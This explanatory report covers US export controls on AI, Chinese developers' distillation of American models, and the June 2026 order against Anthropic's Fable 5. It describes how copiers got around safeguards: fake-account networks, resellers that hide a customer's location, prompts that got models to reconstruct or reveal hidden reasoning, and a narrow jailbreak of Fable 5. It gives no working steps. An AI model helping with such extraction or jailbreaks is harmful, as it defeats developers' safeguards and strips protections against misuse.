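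Publishing the weights avoids some of the problem, because foreign customers can run the model on their own chips. Fireworks, an American company that hosts open-weight models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was twice the daily volume of OpenAI's service for software developers at the end of March. A Chinese developer earns less from this use than from its own paid service, but it gains users without needing chips to serve them.

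### Did the controls push China toward open models?

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) combined data on Chinese policy documents, open-model releases, activity on the software-sharing site GitHub, scientific papers, the companies behind those papers, and US patents. They argue that the controls made open models more valuable to Chinese developers, who could run and adapt them without depending on foreign suppliers.

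The researchers' main test covers the five weeks before and after four US policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They counted how often developers "forked" software projects, that is, copied them into their own accounts to work on. After these events, forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project per week among developers the researchers associated with China, and by 0.012 among those they associated with the United States.

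The researchers guessed each developer's region from the time of day and assigned the 18 hours from 00:00 through 17:59 to China. If they used Universal Time, GitHub's standard, those hours include the European working day and the morning on the US East Coast. Even if forks rose evenly around the clock, the Chinese group would show an increase about three times as large as the one in the remaining six hours. The actual difference was twelvefold, so the long window can't explain all of it, but much of the activity attributed to China may have come from elsewhere. DeepSeek also released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls, and that release alone could have caused a burst of forks.

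Jin and colleagues also found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers published more papers on topics such as model compression and efficient training, relative to American researchers. They compared the number of papers, not the share of each country's research. China's total output of AI papers was growing rapidly, so the difference could have widened even if its researchers had not changed what they studied.

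The researchers rightly describe their results as associations. China's government was already promoting open collaboration in 2015, and Meta released open-weight models without a chip shortage. Newer companies also publish weights to attract users who would not otherwise try their models. Chip scarcity has probably strengthened China's preference for open models, but it is unlikely to have created it.

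### What would the lag be without the controls?

The effect of the controls is the difference between China's actual lag and the lag it would have had without them. If Chinese models are six months behind and would otherwise have been two months behind, the controls added four months to the lag. If they would have been six months behind anyway, the controls had no effect on the best models. A small lag by itself therefore doesn't show whether the controls have held China back.

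Data from before the controls doesn't help much because the modern race between language models began with ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the first rule. Chinese companies could also still buy H800s for another year. The size of the lag also depends on the help China gets from American progress. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's own compute, talent and data from what it takes from the United States, such as smuggled chips and American models' outputs. They ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down.

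A simple model shows how the lag might depend on compute. Suppose that two countries use the same methods and that capability depends only on effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for improvements in methods. Then:

lag in years = log(US compute / Chinese compute) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

The world's AI compute has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If better methods also triple what each chip can achieve each year, effective compute grows about tenfold a year. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, which at that rate puts China about 10 months behind. Halving China's compute would lengthen the lag by less than four months, and doubling it would shorten the lag by the same amount.

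The real lag is somewhat shorter than 10 months, perhaps because methods improve faster than assumed or because Chinese developers learn from American models. Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the compute gap, losing half its chips would put a country only a few months further behind, but it would halve the number of users the country could serve and experiments it could run. Comparing countries' best models is therefore a poor way to measure the effect of export controls.

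Developers can also prioritize training their best model at the expense of everything else. Suppose an American developer has 100 units of compute and spends 10 on its main training run and 90 on experiments and customers. A Chinese developer with 20 units can match that training run, but has only 10 units left for everything else. The two models might be equally good at launch, even though the American company can test nine times as many ideas or serve nine times as many people. Over time, fewer experiments should lead to fewer discoveries, and the lag could grow.

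#### The case that the controls have failed

After four years of controls, Chinese developers are still close behind and may be getting closer. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* puts the lag at three to five months, down from six to nine months. Chinese companies have also learned to use compute efficiently and to build communities around their open models, and they will keep those advantages even if Washington tightens the rules.

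Access to chips doesn't guarantee a better model either. Amazon can buy any chip it wants, but on December 3 its Ergo, the best American open-weight model on the index that Raschka used, was 177 days behind the frontier, while K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The French company Mistral could also buy American chips freely, but its Medium 3 model scored lower on the ECI in May 2025 than DeepSeek-R1 did in January. If talent and good decisions matter this much, the controls may have little influence on who builds the best models.

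#### The case that the controls are working

Supporters of the controls can use the same comparison. If Chinese companies outperform well-supplied rivals despite a chip shortage, they might be leading the world with enough chips. China has the engineers, money and electricity to compete, but it has never taken the overall lead on the ECI.

Chinese companies have also got around the controls through smuggling, rentals abroad and chips that Nvidia designed to fit the rules. A small lag under weak enforcement doesn't show that strict enforcement would fail. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as the United States tightens its restrictions on chips and copying.

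The controls have probably delayed China's best models by a few months at most, but they have probably done considerably more to reduce the amount of AI that China can run. The evidence for this larger effect is mainly the size of the compute gap, since Chinese companies publish little about how many experiments they run or how many customers they turn away. Huawei's admission that it can't meet demand for its chips is also consistent with it.

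The remote-access rule may provide better evidence. If it cuts off much of the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, and chips matter as much as supporters of the controls believe, the lag should start to grow during 2027. But American companies are also trying to stop the copying of their models, and more H200s could still enter China, so it will be difficult to tell how much of any change in the lag is due to the rule.

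## How much can a developer gain by training on a rival's outputs?

Distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, lets Chinese developers who are short of chips benefit from models that American companies trained on much larger clusters. It can save a developer a lot of work in areas where its own model is weak, but the developer still needs a good base model and a great deal of further training. US agencies call distillation the core of Chinese companies' AI strategy, but the public evidence does not support a claim that strong.

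### How does distillation work?

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google named the method "distillation" in 2015. They used it to pass what a large model (the teacher) had learned to a smaller one (the student).

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After the words "She parked her", a teacher might give "car" 60%, "bike" 20% and "van" 10%. Training adjusts the student's weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

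loss = −Σ (teacher's probability for a token × log of the student's probability for it)

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary, and it is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Ordinary text shows the student only the word the writer chose. The teacher's probabilities also show that "bike" and "van" would have made sense, so the student learns more from each example.

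The researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that customers of a paid service can't use this method. The service returns the tokens the model picked, but not the probabilities of the others. A customer could estimate those by asking the same question thousands of times, but would have to do this for every token in every answer. The two models may also divide text into different tokens, in which case their probabilities can't be compared directly.

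Most people now use "distillation" to mean something simpler. A developer sends many prompts to the stronger model and keeps the good answers, such as those with the right result or with code that runs. It then trains its own model to predict these answers token by token, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The formula above still applies, except that the token the teacher wrote is assigned a probability of 100% and every other token zero. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a typical set has around a million prompts and that getting the prompts is now often the hardest part.

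Reasoning traces are especially valuable to a developer training on a rival's outputs. If the rival's model answers a hard mathematics problem with just "42", the developer's model can memorize the answer but learns nothing about how to solve the next problem. Lambert thinks answers without traces would be very hard to train on.

After fine-tuning, developers use reinforcement learning. The stronger model can help here too, by writing practice problems or grading the student's attempts.

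Distillation is a normal part of AI development, and US companies regularly distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about unauthorized distillation, which breaks the model owner's terms or access limits. US companies call this a distillation attack.

### How does it differ from stealing a model?

Anyone who steals a model's weights has the whole model, including abilities that nobody has tested, and can run it the same day on suitable chips. A company that distills the model gets only text. It still needs its own base model and the chips to train it, and that model will improve mainly in the fields that the company's prompts covered.

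A model trained on a rival's outputs can still end up better than the rival's model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us" (Associated Press, 2026). In Interconnects, Lambert gives a counterexample from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus. He believes this was largely because Sonnet had learned from internal versions of Opus. He thinks Chinese developers are unlikely to overtake American ones this way, but he doesn't rule it out.

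However, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using AI to make biological weapons or attack computers. This seems plausible, because a developer who wants useful answers has little reason to keep the original model's refusals. Someone who steals a model's weights can also remove its safeguards, but has to do so deliberately.

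US officials often call distillation theft, but the research institute LawAI points out that a model's ordinary outputs are hard to claim as trade secrets because anyone with an account can get them. The claim would be stronger for hidden reasoning traces.

### What have American companies and agencies alleged?

OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation as early as January 2025, but declined to give Fortune (2025) details of its evidence. In February 2026, OpenAI complained to Congress about DeepSeek, and Google said that a single campaign had sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*.

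Anthropic gave the most detail. On February 23 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it had linked the accounts to each company through network addresses and the technical data attached to requests. It traced some of that data to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched some to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

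In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported this from a letter Anthropic had sent to two senators. The Washington think tank SCSP, in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, puts the total for both disclosures at over 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts, but cautions that these are Anthropic's allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

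On July 22, a few days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

On September 8, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It also called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

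Three weeks later, OpenAI said that people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company gave no technical evidence for blaming Moonshot. OpenAI said it was withholding further details for security reasons.

#### How have the accused responded?

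The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer the Associated Press when it asked about the advisory. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, mocked the July accusation by pointing out that Fable 5 had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15. He joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

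DeepSeek had said earlier, in a 2025 *Nature* paper about R1, that it had not deliberately trained the underlying base model on other models' outputs. It acknowledged that the web pages it collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

The Chinese government has been more forceful. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce said that there was no evidence for the accusations and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). In September, the ministry accused the United States of seeking a monopoly on AI and threatened countermeasures if it used the accusations as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

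The ministry is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the complaint about fake accounts. American companies can use open-weight Chinese models without deceiving anyone. But Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese developer that wants many of Claude's answers has to get around Anthropic's rules.

Anthropic's February account is the most convincing of the accusations because it explains how the company identified each campaign. Still, outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's logs, and the company has a stake in the conclusion because it competes with the companies it accused and supports export controls. It argues that a significant part of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation, so people are wrong to take that progress as a sign that the controls have failed.

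### How much training data could the companies have collected?

In Interconnects, Lambert estimates how much text the February campaigns could have produced. He assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges and MiniMax's 13 million make 16.4 million, so:

16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

Lambert rounds this to 150 to 400 billion. For comparison, Olmo 3, an open American model that he helped build, used a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens. The two campaigns could therefore have supplied roughly eight to 20 times as much, and Lambert considers ten times as much a reasonable amount to use. The same assumption gives these figures for each company:

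| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers that avoid censored topics | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, vision | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, long tasks | 288 to 720 billion |

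DeepSeek is the best known of these companies, but its share is tiny. Lambert expected the data to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and suspected that a small team had collected it without much of the company knowing.

The figures depend heavily on the number of tokens per exchange, which Anthropic did not publish. A programming agent usually sends the whole conversation so far with each new request, so the same text can appear in dozens of exchanges. If each exchange contained only 1,000 new tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected about 16 billion tokens, less than the Olmo 3 set. The agencies' phrase "billions of tokens" is compatible with either figure.

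Some of the exchanges may not have produced training data. Anthropic says that the networks of fake accounts mixed distillation requests with requests from other customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax also used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, for its own software work, which is different from training on the model's answers, even if both break the rules.

Buying the data would be cheap by the industry's standards. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost about $2.3 million to $6 million. According to the advisory, developers pay less than the usual price by sharing premium subscriptions among their staff.

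OpenAI's figures suggest a much smaller amount of data. On July 24 and 25, when activity peaked, it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. Even if each prompt yielded 25,000 tokens, the total would be 400 million, or 2% of the Olmo 3 set. OpenAI may have seen only part of the campaign, and hidden reasoning is worth more per token than ordinary answers, but 400 million tokens would not help a developer much.

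### Do the dates support the accusations?

The advisory lists 12 American models that it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the models on the list came out:

| Release date | American models on the DeepSeek list |
|---|---|
| Before R1 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| February to July 2025 | Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, Grok 4 |
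| August and September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The other two names, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't match any OpenAI product exactly. At least eight of the 12 models could not have contributed to the original R1.

The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and it could have used Claude 3.7 for either update. But this doesn't explain the three models from August and September, which came out after the period the advisory gives. Perhaps the agencies combined a list of all the models DeepSeek had used with the names of its most famous products. If so, DeepSeek may well have distilled American models, but the list doesn't show that it built the original R1 that way.

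Other entries have similar problems. The advisory says that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out about three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro. Again, the agencies might mean an updated version of M2. The Moonshot list includes GPT-oss-20b, but that is an open-weight OpenAI model, so a developer can train on its outputs without deceiving anyone.

#### Did Fable 5 help train Kimi K3?

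The advisory also says that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Xian's figure of 15 days understates the time available. The US government restricted Fable 5 on June 12, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, but customers were already using it by then. They regained access on July 1. Moonshot could have collected answers before June 12 and still had about five weeks before it announced K3 on July 16.

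Five weeks is enough to fine-tune a model, but a company would normally need months to train a base model with 2.8 trillion weights. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, because fine-tuning is only the start of a long process of generating more data, filtering it and running reinforcement learning. The claims are compatible if Moonshot collected a lot of Fable 5's answers but had little time to use them. Fable 5 might have improved K3 slightly at the end, but it can't account for most of K3's ability.

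The timing of the campaign that OpenAI described fits K3 even less well. OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on July 1, and the peak came more than a week after K3's announcement. Any data that Moonshot collected then would have been more useful for K3.1 Pro, which came out in October.

### Why might reinforcement learning make distillation less important?

Fine-tuning contributes less to a model's final performance than it used to. Developers have since put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, where a rival's answers are of little direct use. A model learns best from its own attempts, because they contain the mistakes it makes. Lambert notes in Interconnects that generating these attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and that another model can't generate them for it.

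Beren, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distillation mainly gives a model a good starting point. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts. In 64 attempts, it has only about a 6% chance of succeeding at least once, and without a success it has nothing to learn from. If fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers raises its success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 96%, and reinforcement learning can then improve the model further.

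This starting point is helpful but not essential. In 2025, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model using only reinforcement learning, without examples of reasoning from another model. Its score on a US mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The method was less efficient, and the model produced some odd outputs, such as answers that mixed languages. The test was also imperfect because the base model had been trained on web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models. But DeepSeek didn't need a large private collection of reasoning traces to get most of the improvement.

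Chinese developers have other sources of training examples. American companies pay experts in fields like medicine and finance to solve problems and write out their reasoning, and Beren thinks Chinese companies could do the same. They distill American models instead because it is much cheaper and gives similar quality. They can also train on the outputs of one another's open-weight models, which are good enough for many skills. Losing access to American models would raise their costs, but Beren doesn't expect it to slow them down much.

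The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. Lambert says that the developers of open reasoning models, including Olmo, have had trouble switching to stronger teachers. A smaller model often works better, and some teachers' outputs make the student worse, so using a rival's outputs well takes research.

#### The case that distillation still matters

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that distillation and reinforcement learning strengthen each other and make China an even faster follower. The example above partly supports this. A developer would need an average of 1,000 attempts per success at the start, but only 20 after fine-tuning. This would save a company short of chips a lot of computation on the hardest problems, though the saving shrinks as the model improves.

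Distillation helps most when a developer enters a new field. Lambert gives the example of a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. A Chinese developer could collect a frontier model's solutions and use them to get started, without finding out for itself what good solutions look like.

A stronger model could also help during reinforcement learning by grading the student's attempts. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude for this. Lambert doubts it had much effect, because the number of exchanges was small, such grades are unreliable, and the best models are too expensive to use for every attempt.

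Computing power is a small part of what the developers gain. Suppose a teacher model uses 100 billion weights for each token, which takes about 200 billion operations. Generating 400 billion tokens would then take 0.08 trillion trillion operations, little more than 1% of Epoch AI's estimate for training Kimi K2.5. The answers are valuable mainly because the teacher is good, and the American developer has already paid for the research that made it good.

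#### Is distillation the core of China's strategy?

The advisory infers from the scale and sophistication of these companies' campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of their work. But a company can collect a huge amount of data and gain little from it. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to train the same model with and without the data, and no accused company has published such a comparison. Benchmarks don't help much because, as SCSP acknowledges, they can't separate Chinese developers' own progress from progress they copied.

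In the previous section's simple model of the capability lag, if distillation were worth as much as doubling China's compute, it would shorten the lag by less than four months. The true effect is probably smaller for general ability and larger in a few fields, such as programming agents, where Claude's outputs were unusually useful for training in early 2026. Distillation would therefore be a useful shortcut for companies that are already capable, but they would need to keep using it, because each new American model makes answers from older ones less valuable.

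### How well do the defenses work?

American developers use several defenses at once. None has stopped determined copiers, though together they probably make distillation slower and more expensive.

#### Detecting suspicious accounts

Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar prompts that focus on a few valuable skills and come from accounts that seem coordinated. A campaign can rarely be detected from a single account. Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges average about 1,150 per account over 45 days, or 26 a day, which is normal for a busy programmer.

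Banning accounts has only a temporary effect. Operators replace them within hours, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, and Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once. OpenAI took almost four weeks to shut down the July campaign after first noticing unusual activity. Anthropic announced stronger detection and identity checks in February, yet the Alibaba campaign that began two months later was larger than the three earlier ones combined. Those measures may have limited the campaign's size, but they didn't prevent large-scale copying.

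Stricter detection also flags more innocent customers. Suppose one in 1,000 accounts belongs to a copier, and a detector catches 90% of copiers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Out of a million accounts, it would flag 900 copiers and 9,990 ordinary customers. If a company banned every flagged account, more than 90% of the bans would hit ordinary customers, so it needs further evidence, which takes time to gather.

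#### Hiding the reasoning

Google stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning traces, probably because it feared distillation, according to Lambert. The change somewhat hindered outside researchers who had relied on the traces. If Lambert is right that answers without traces make poor training data, hiding the traces is one of the more effective defenses.

Copiers have found ways around the protections on models' reasoning. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers. A reconstruction may differ from what the model did, but it can still teach a student model to work step by step. The campaign that OpenAI described in September got OpenAI's models to reproduce their protected reasoning in readable form. OpenAI has fixed the flaw and shared information with other developers, and it says that other companies' models have the same weakness.

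#### Blocking countries

Regional blocks stop customers who follow the rules. Others use "transfer stations", resellers that pass requests to American models and hide where the requests came from. Copiers can also reach the models through cloud companies and other services that sell access to many models, so the developer may never see who the real customer is. In one respect, a block makes copiers harder to detect, because ordinary Chinese users have to hide their location too. SCSP notes that using a transfer station doesn't prove someone is distilling a model.

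The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers, cloud companies and resellers compare what they see. This should help against campaigns that spread requests across several services to avoid detection, but companies would have to share information about their customers with competitors.

#### Altering the answers

The advisory also recommends subtly changing the answers that suspected copiers receive, to make them less useful for training. One advantage over a ban is that a copier who doesn't notice the change won't open a new account. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards of this kind that would not affect legitimate customers, but it reported no results.

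Altering answers to hinder copying is probably least effective for coding and mathematics, the skills that copiers want most, because a developer can run the code or check the solution and discard anything that fails. It can also send the same prompt from several accounts and compare the results. The agencies say that Chinese companies already use quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Small changes to style or reasoning would be harder to spot, but they might do less damage.

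If a company secretly gives worse answers to everyone its detector flags, the effect on innocent customers is more serious than a ban. Banned customers know they have lost their accounts and can complain, but a hospital or an engineering firm could rely on the worse answers without knowing that anything is wrong.

#### Keeping the best models private

A developer could also stop selling open access to its best models and offer them only inside its own products. That would make automated copying harder, though copiers could still collect answers through the products. In Interconnects, Lambert doubts that any leading developer will risk this for long. Other companies build software on these services, and a developer that withdrew its best model would send those customers to its competitors, including Chinese ones.

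## Can export controls be applied to AI models?

The US government has tried twice to control AI models through export law. A January 2025 rule covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the government never enforced it. A June 2026 order barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models and lasted 18 days. Export law suits weights fairly well, because they are a file that someone can send abroad, but it is a poor fit for the use of a model over a network, where the customer receives only answers.

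### The 2025 control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, covering the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Developers would have needed a license to send these weights to any country. BIS planned to refuse applications by default for most destinations and approve them by default for 18 close allies. It wanted to check every application because weights are easy to copy, and a terrorist group that obtained them even once could keep the model's full abilities permanently.

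The control also applied to foreign developers who trained their models on chips covered by US rules. A French company that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips in Paris would have needed US permission to give the weights to a Brazilian company.

BIS deliberately put no new restrictions on using a model through an app or a programming interface (API), since the rule's purpose was to control where the weights were stored. The rule also exempted the foreign employees of American and allied companies, so a laboratory in San Francisco could have kept its Chinese engineers working on a controlled model.

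BIS exempted open-weight models because it knew of none trained with that much compute and judged the best of them weaker than the best closed models. It also thought the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being. For example, small research groups could use open models to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies had built some of the best translation tools on them.

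A closed model was also exempt if it was no more capable than the best open-weight model, because there would be little reason to steal it. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so most closed models would soon have become exempt. The exemption doesn't seem to depend on who published the open model, so a Chinese developer could have exempted an American model by releasing an equally capable one.

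Epoch AI roughly estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute than the control's limit, so the control would probably have missed one of the best-known models of 2025. BIS chose training compute as a stand-in for a model's ability and said it would consider better measures.

Morrison Foerster dates the formal removal of 4E091 to November 19, 2026, although many accounts treat BIS's May 2025 decision not to enforce the rule as the end of the control. The entry was therefore still in the regulations, but unenforced, when the government acted against Anthropic.

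### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in the second week of June 2026. It was a limited version of Mythos 5, which the company offered to only a few customers because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. On June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order that let the government examine advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation was voluntary for developers, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

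On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, quotes the text. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It therefore restricted ordinary use and access by foreign staff, which the 2025 rule had not.

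Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, says it was impossible to comply with the order any other way. Customers don't state their nationality when they sign up, they can hide their location, and an American could pass the models' answers on to a foreigner. Banks check the identities of millions of customers, so "impossible" is too strong as a general claim, but no company could have done this in one evening for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

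#### The government's reasons

The letter didn't explain why the restrictions were needed. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, later said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, or way around Fable 5's safeguards. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026) reports this account in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and adds that the partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute.

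Officials told Anthropic that the National Security Agency had verified the jailbreak, according to press coverage summarized in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past*. Another report, from a single source, said the government also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official blamed the order on the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns.

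#### Anthropic's reply

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix its flaws. The model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic said that outside testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly, and that no developer could currently prevent every narrow one. It argued that withdrawing models on this basis would stop almost all new releases.

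These accounts may describe different evidence. Finding a minor flaw is much easier than building a working attack, and Anthropic could comment only on the demonstration it had been shown. Anthropic's statement also doesn't address the claim that it refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. On the other hand, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which is hard to explain if those abilities were the danger.

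An earlier dispute with Anthropic made people suspicious of the government's motives. In February, the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to loosen contract terms against using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. That is evidence of hostility, but Hegseth didn't issue the order, and officials who are hostile to a company can still have a real security concern.

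#### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and talks continued daily. On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 without a license. This covered the partners' foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he didn't explain what that meant, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted.

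The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic said in a brief announcement, reproduced in Willison (2026), that access would start to return the next day, and it mentioned no conditions. The June 26 promise is therefore the best indication of what the government got in return.

On the day of the partial relief, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. This may show that one letter can influence a whole industry, since other developers now had reason to consult officials before a release. In August, the administration introduced a voluntary framework for testing models' cyber abilities before release. Tech Brew reports that the framework covers only the most advanced closed models, so open-weight models were again left out.

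### Did the government have the legal power?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a license for something, effective immediately. BIS had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says that applying one to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

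That breadth is harder to defend because the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence services in a limited set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter didn't say how the two models would help such services. It is also unclear why a nurse in Canada should need a license under this regulation. The letter also cited a law on emerging technologies that allows temporary controls.

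In the letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the process this law requires, which includes consulting other agencies and notifying the public. They also asked whether the department had tested competing models against the same standard.

#### What would the export be?

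Even if the government may control a model, it must show that a foreign customer's use of the model is an export. Rozenshtein, a law professor, separates the things it might be trying to control:

| Possible target | What the foreign user receives | Fit with export law |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Nothing, because they stay on the developer's servers | Good, but mostly affects the developer's foreign staff |
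| Dangerous answers | Text that might help to build or use a controlled item | Arguable, depending on the answer |
| Any use of the model | A service | Weak under existing rules |

The government's best argument for restricting ordinary customers is that a model's answers can be exports. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. If Fable 5 explained to a foreigner how to build such software, the explanation might be an export. But most answers have nothing to do with controlled items, and Lutnick's letter restricted the models without mentioning particular kinds of answers. This argument would therefore justify a ban on all use only as a precaution, if Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers.

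For foreigners inside the United States, the government would have to rely on the deemed export rule, which covers only the release of technology or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable 5 customer types a question and reads the reply without seeing the weights or code.

Commerce could respond that access to a model should count as a release because users might distill it. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The deemed export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can work backward from it to something like the source code. The case for treating distillation as a release seems even weaker, because distillation produces a different model.

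Congress and BIS have both acted as if remote use is generally not an export. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already applied. BIS did not call rental an export even in its November rule on remote access to chips.

#### Could Commerce have listed the models?

Commerce could have put the models on the Commerce Control List, where the rules are public and apply to everyone. Harvard Law Review considers this unlikely because the administration had abandoned entry 4E091, but that entry was still in the regulations and officials could have started enforcing it. They could also have written a new entry quickly, as BIS did in January 2020 when it listed software that trains AI to recognize objects in satellite images, with immediate effect for every country except Canada.

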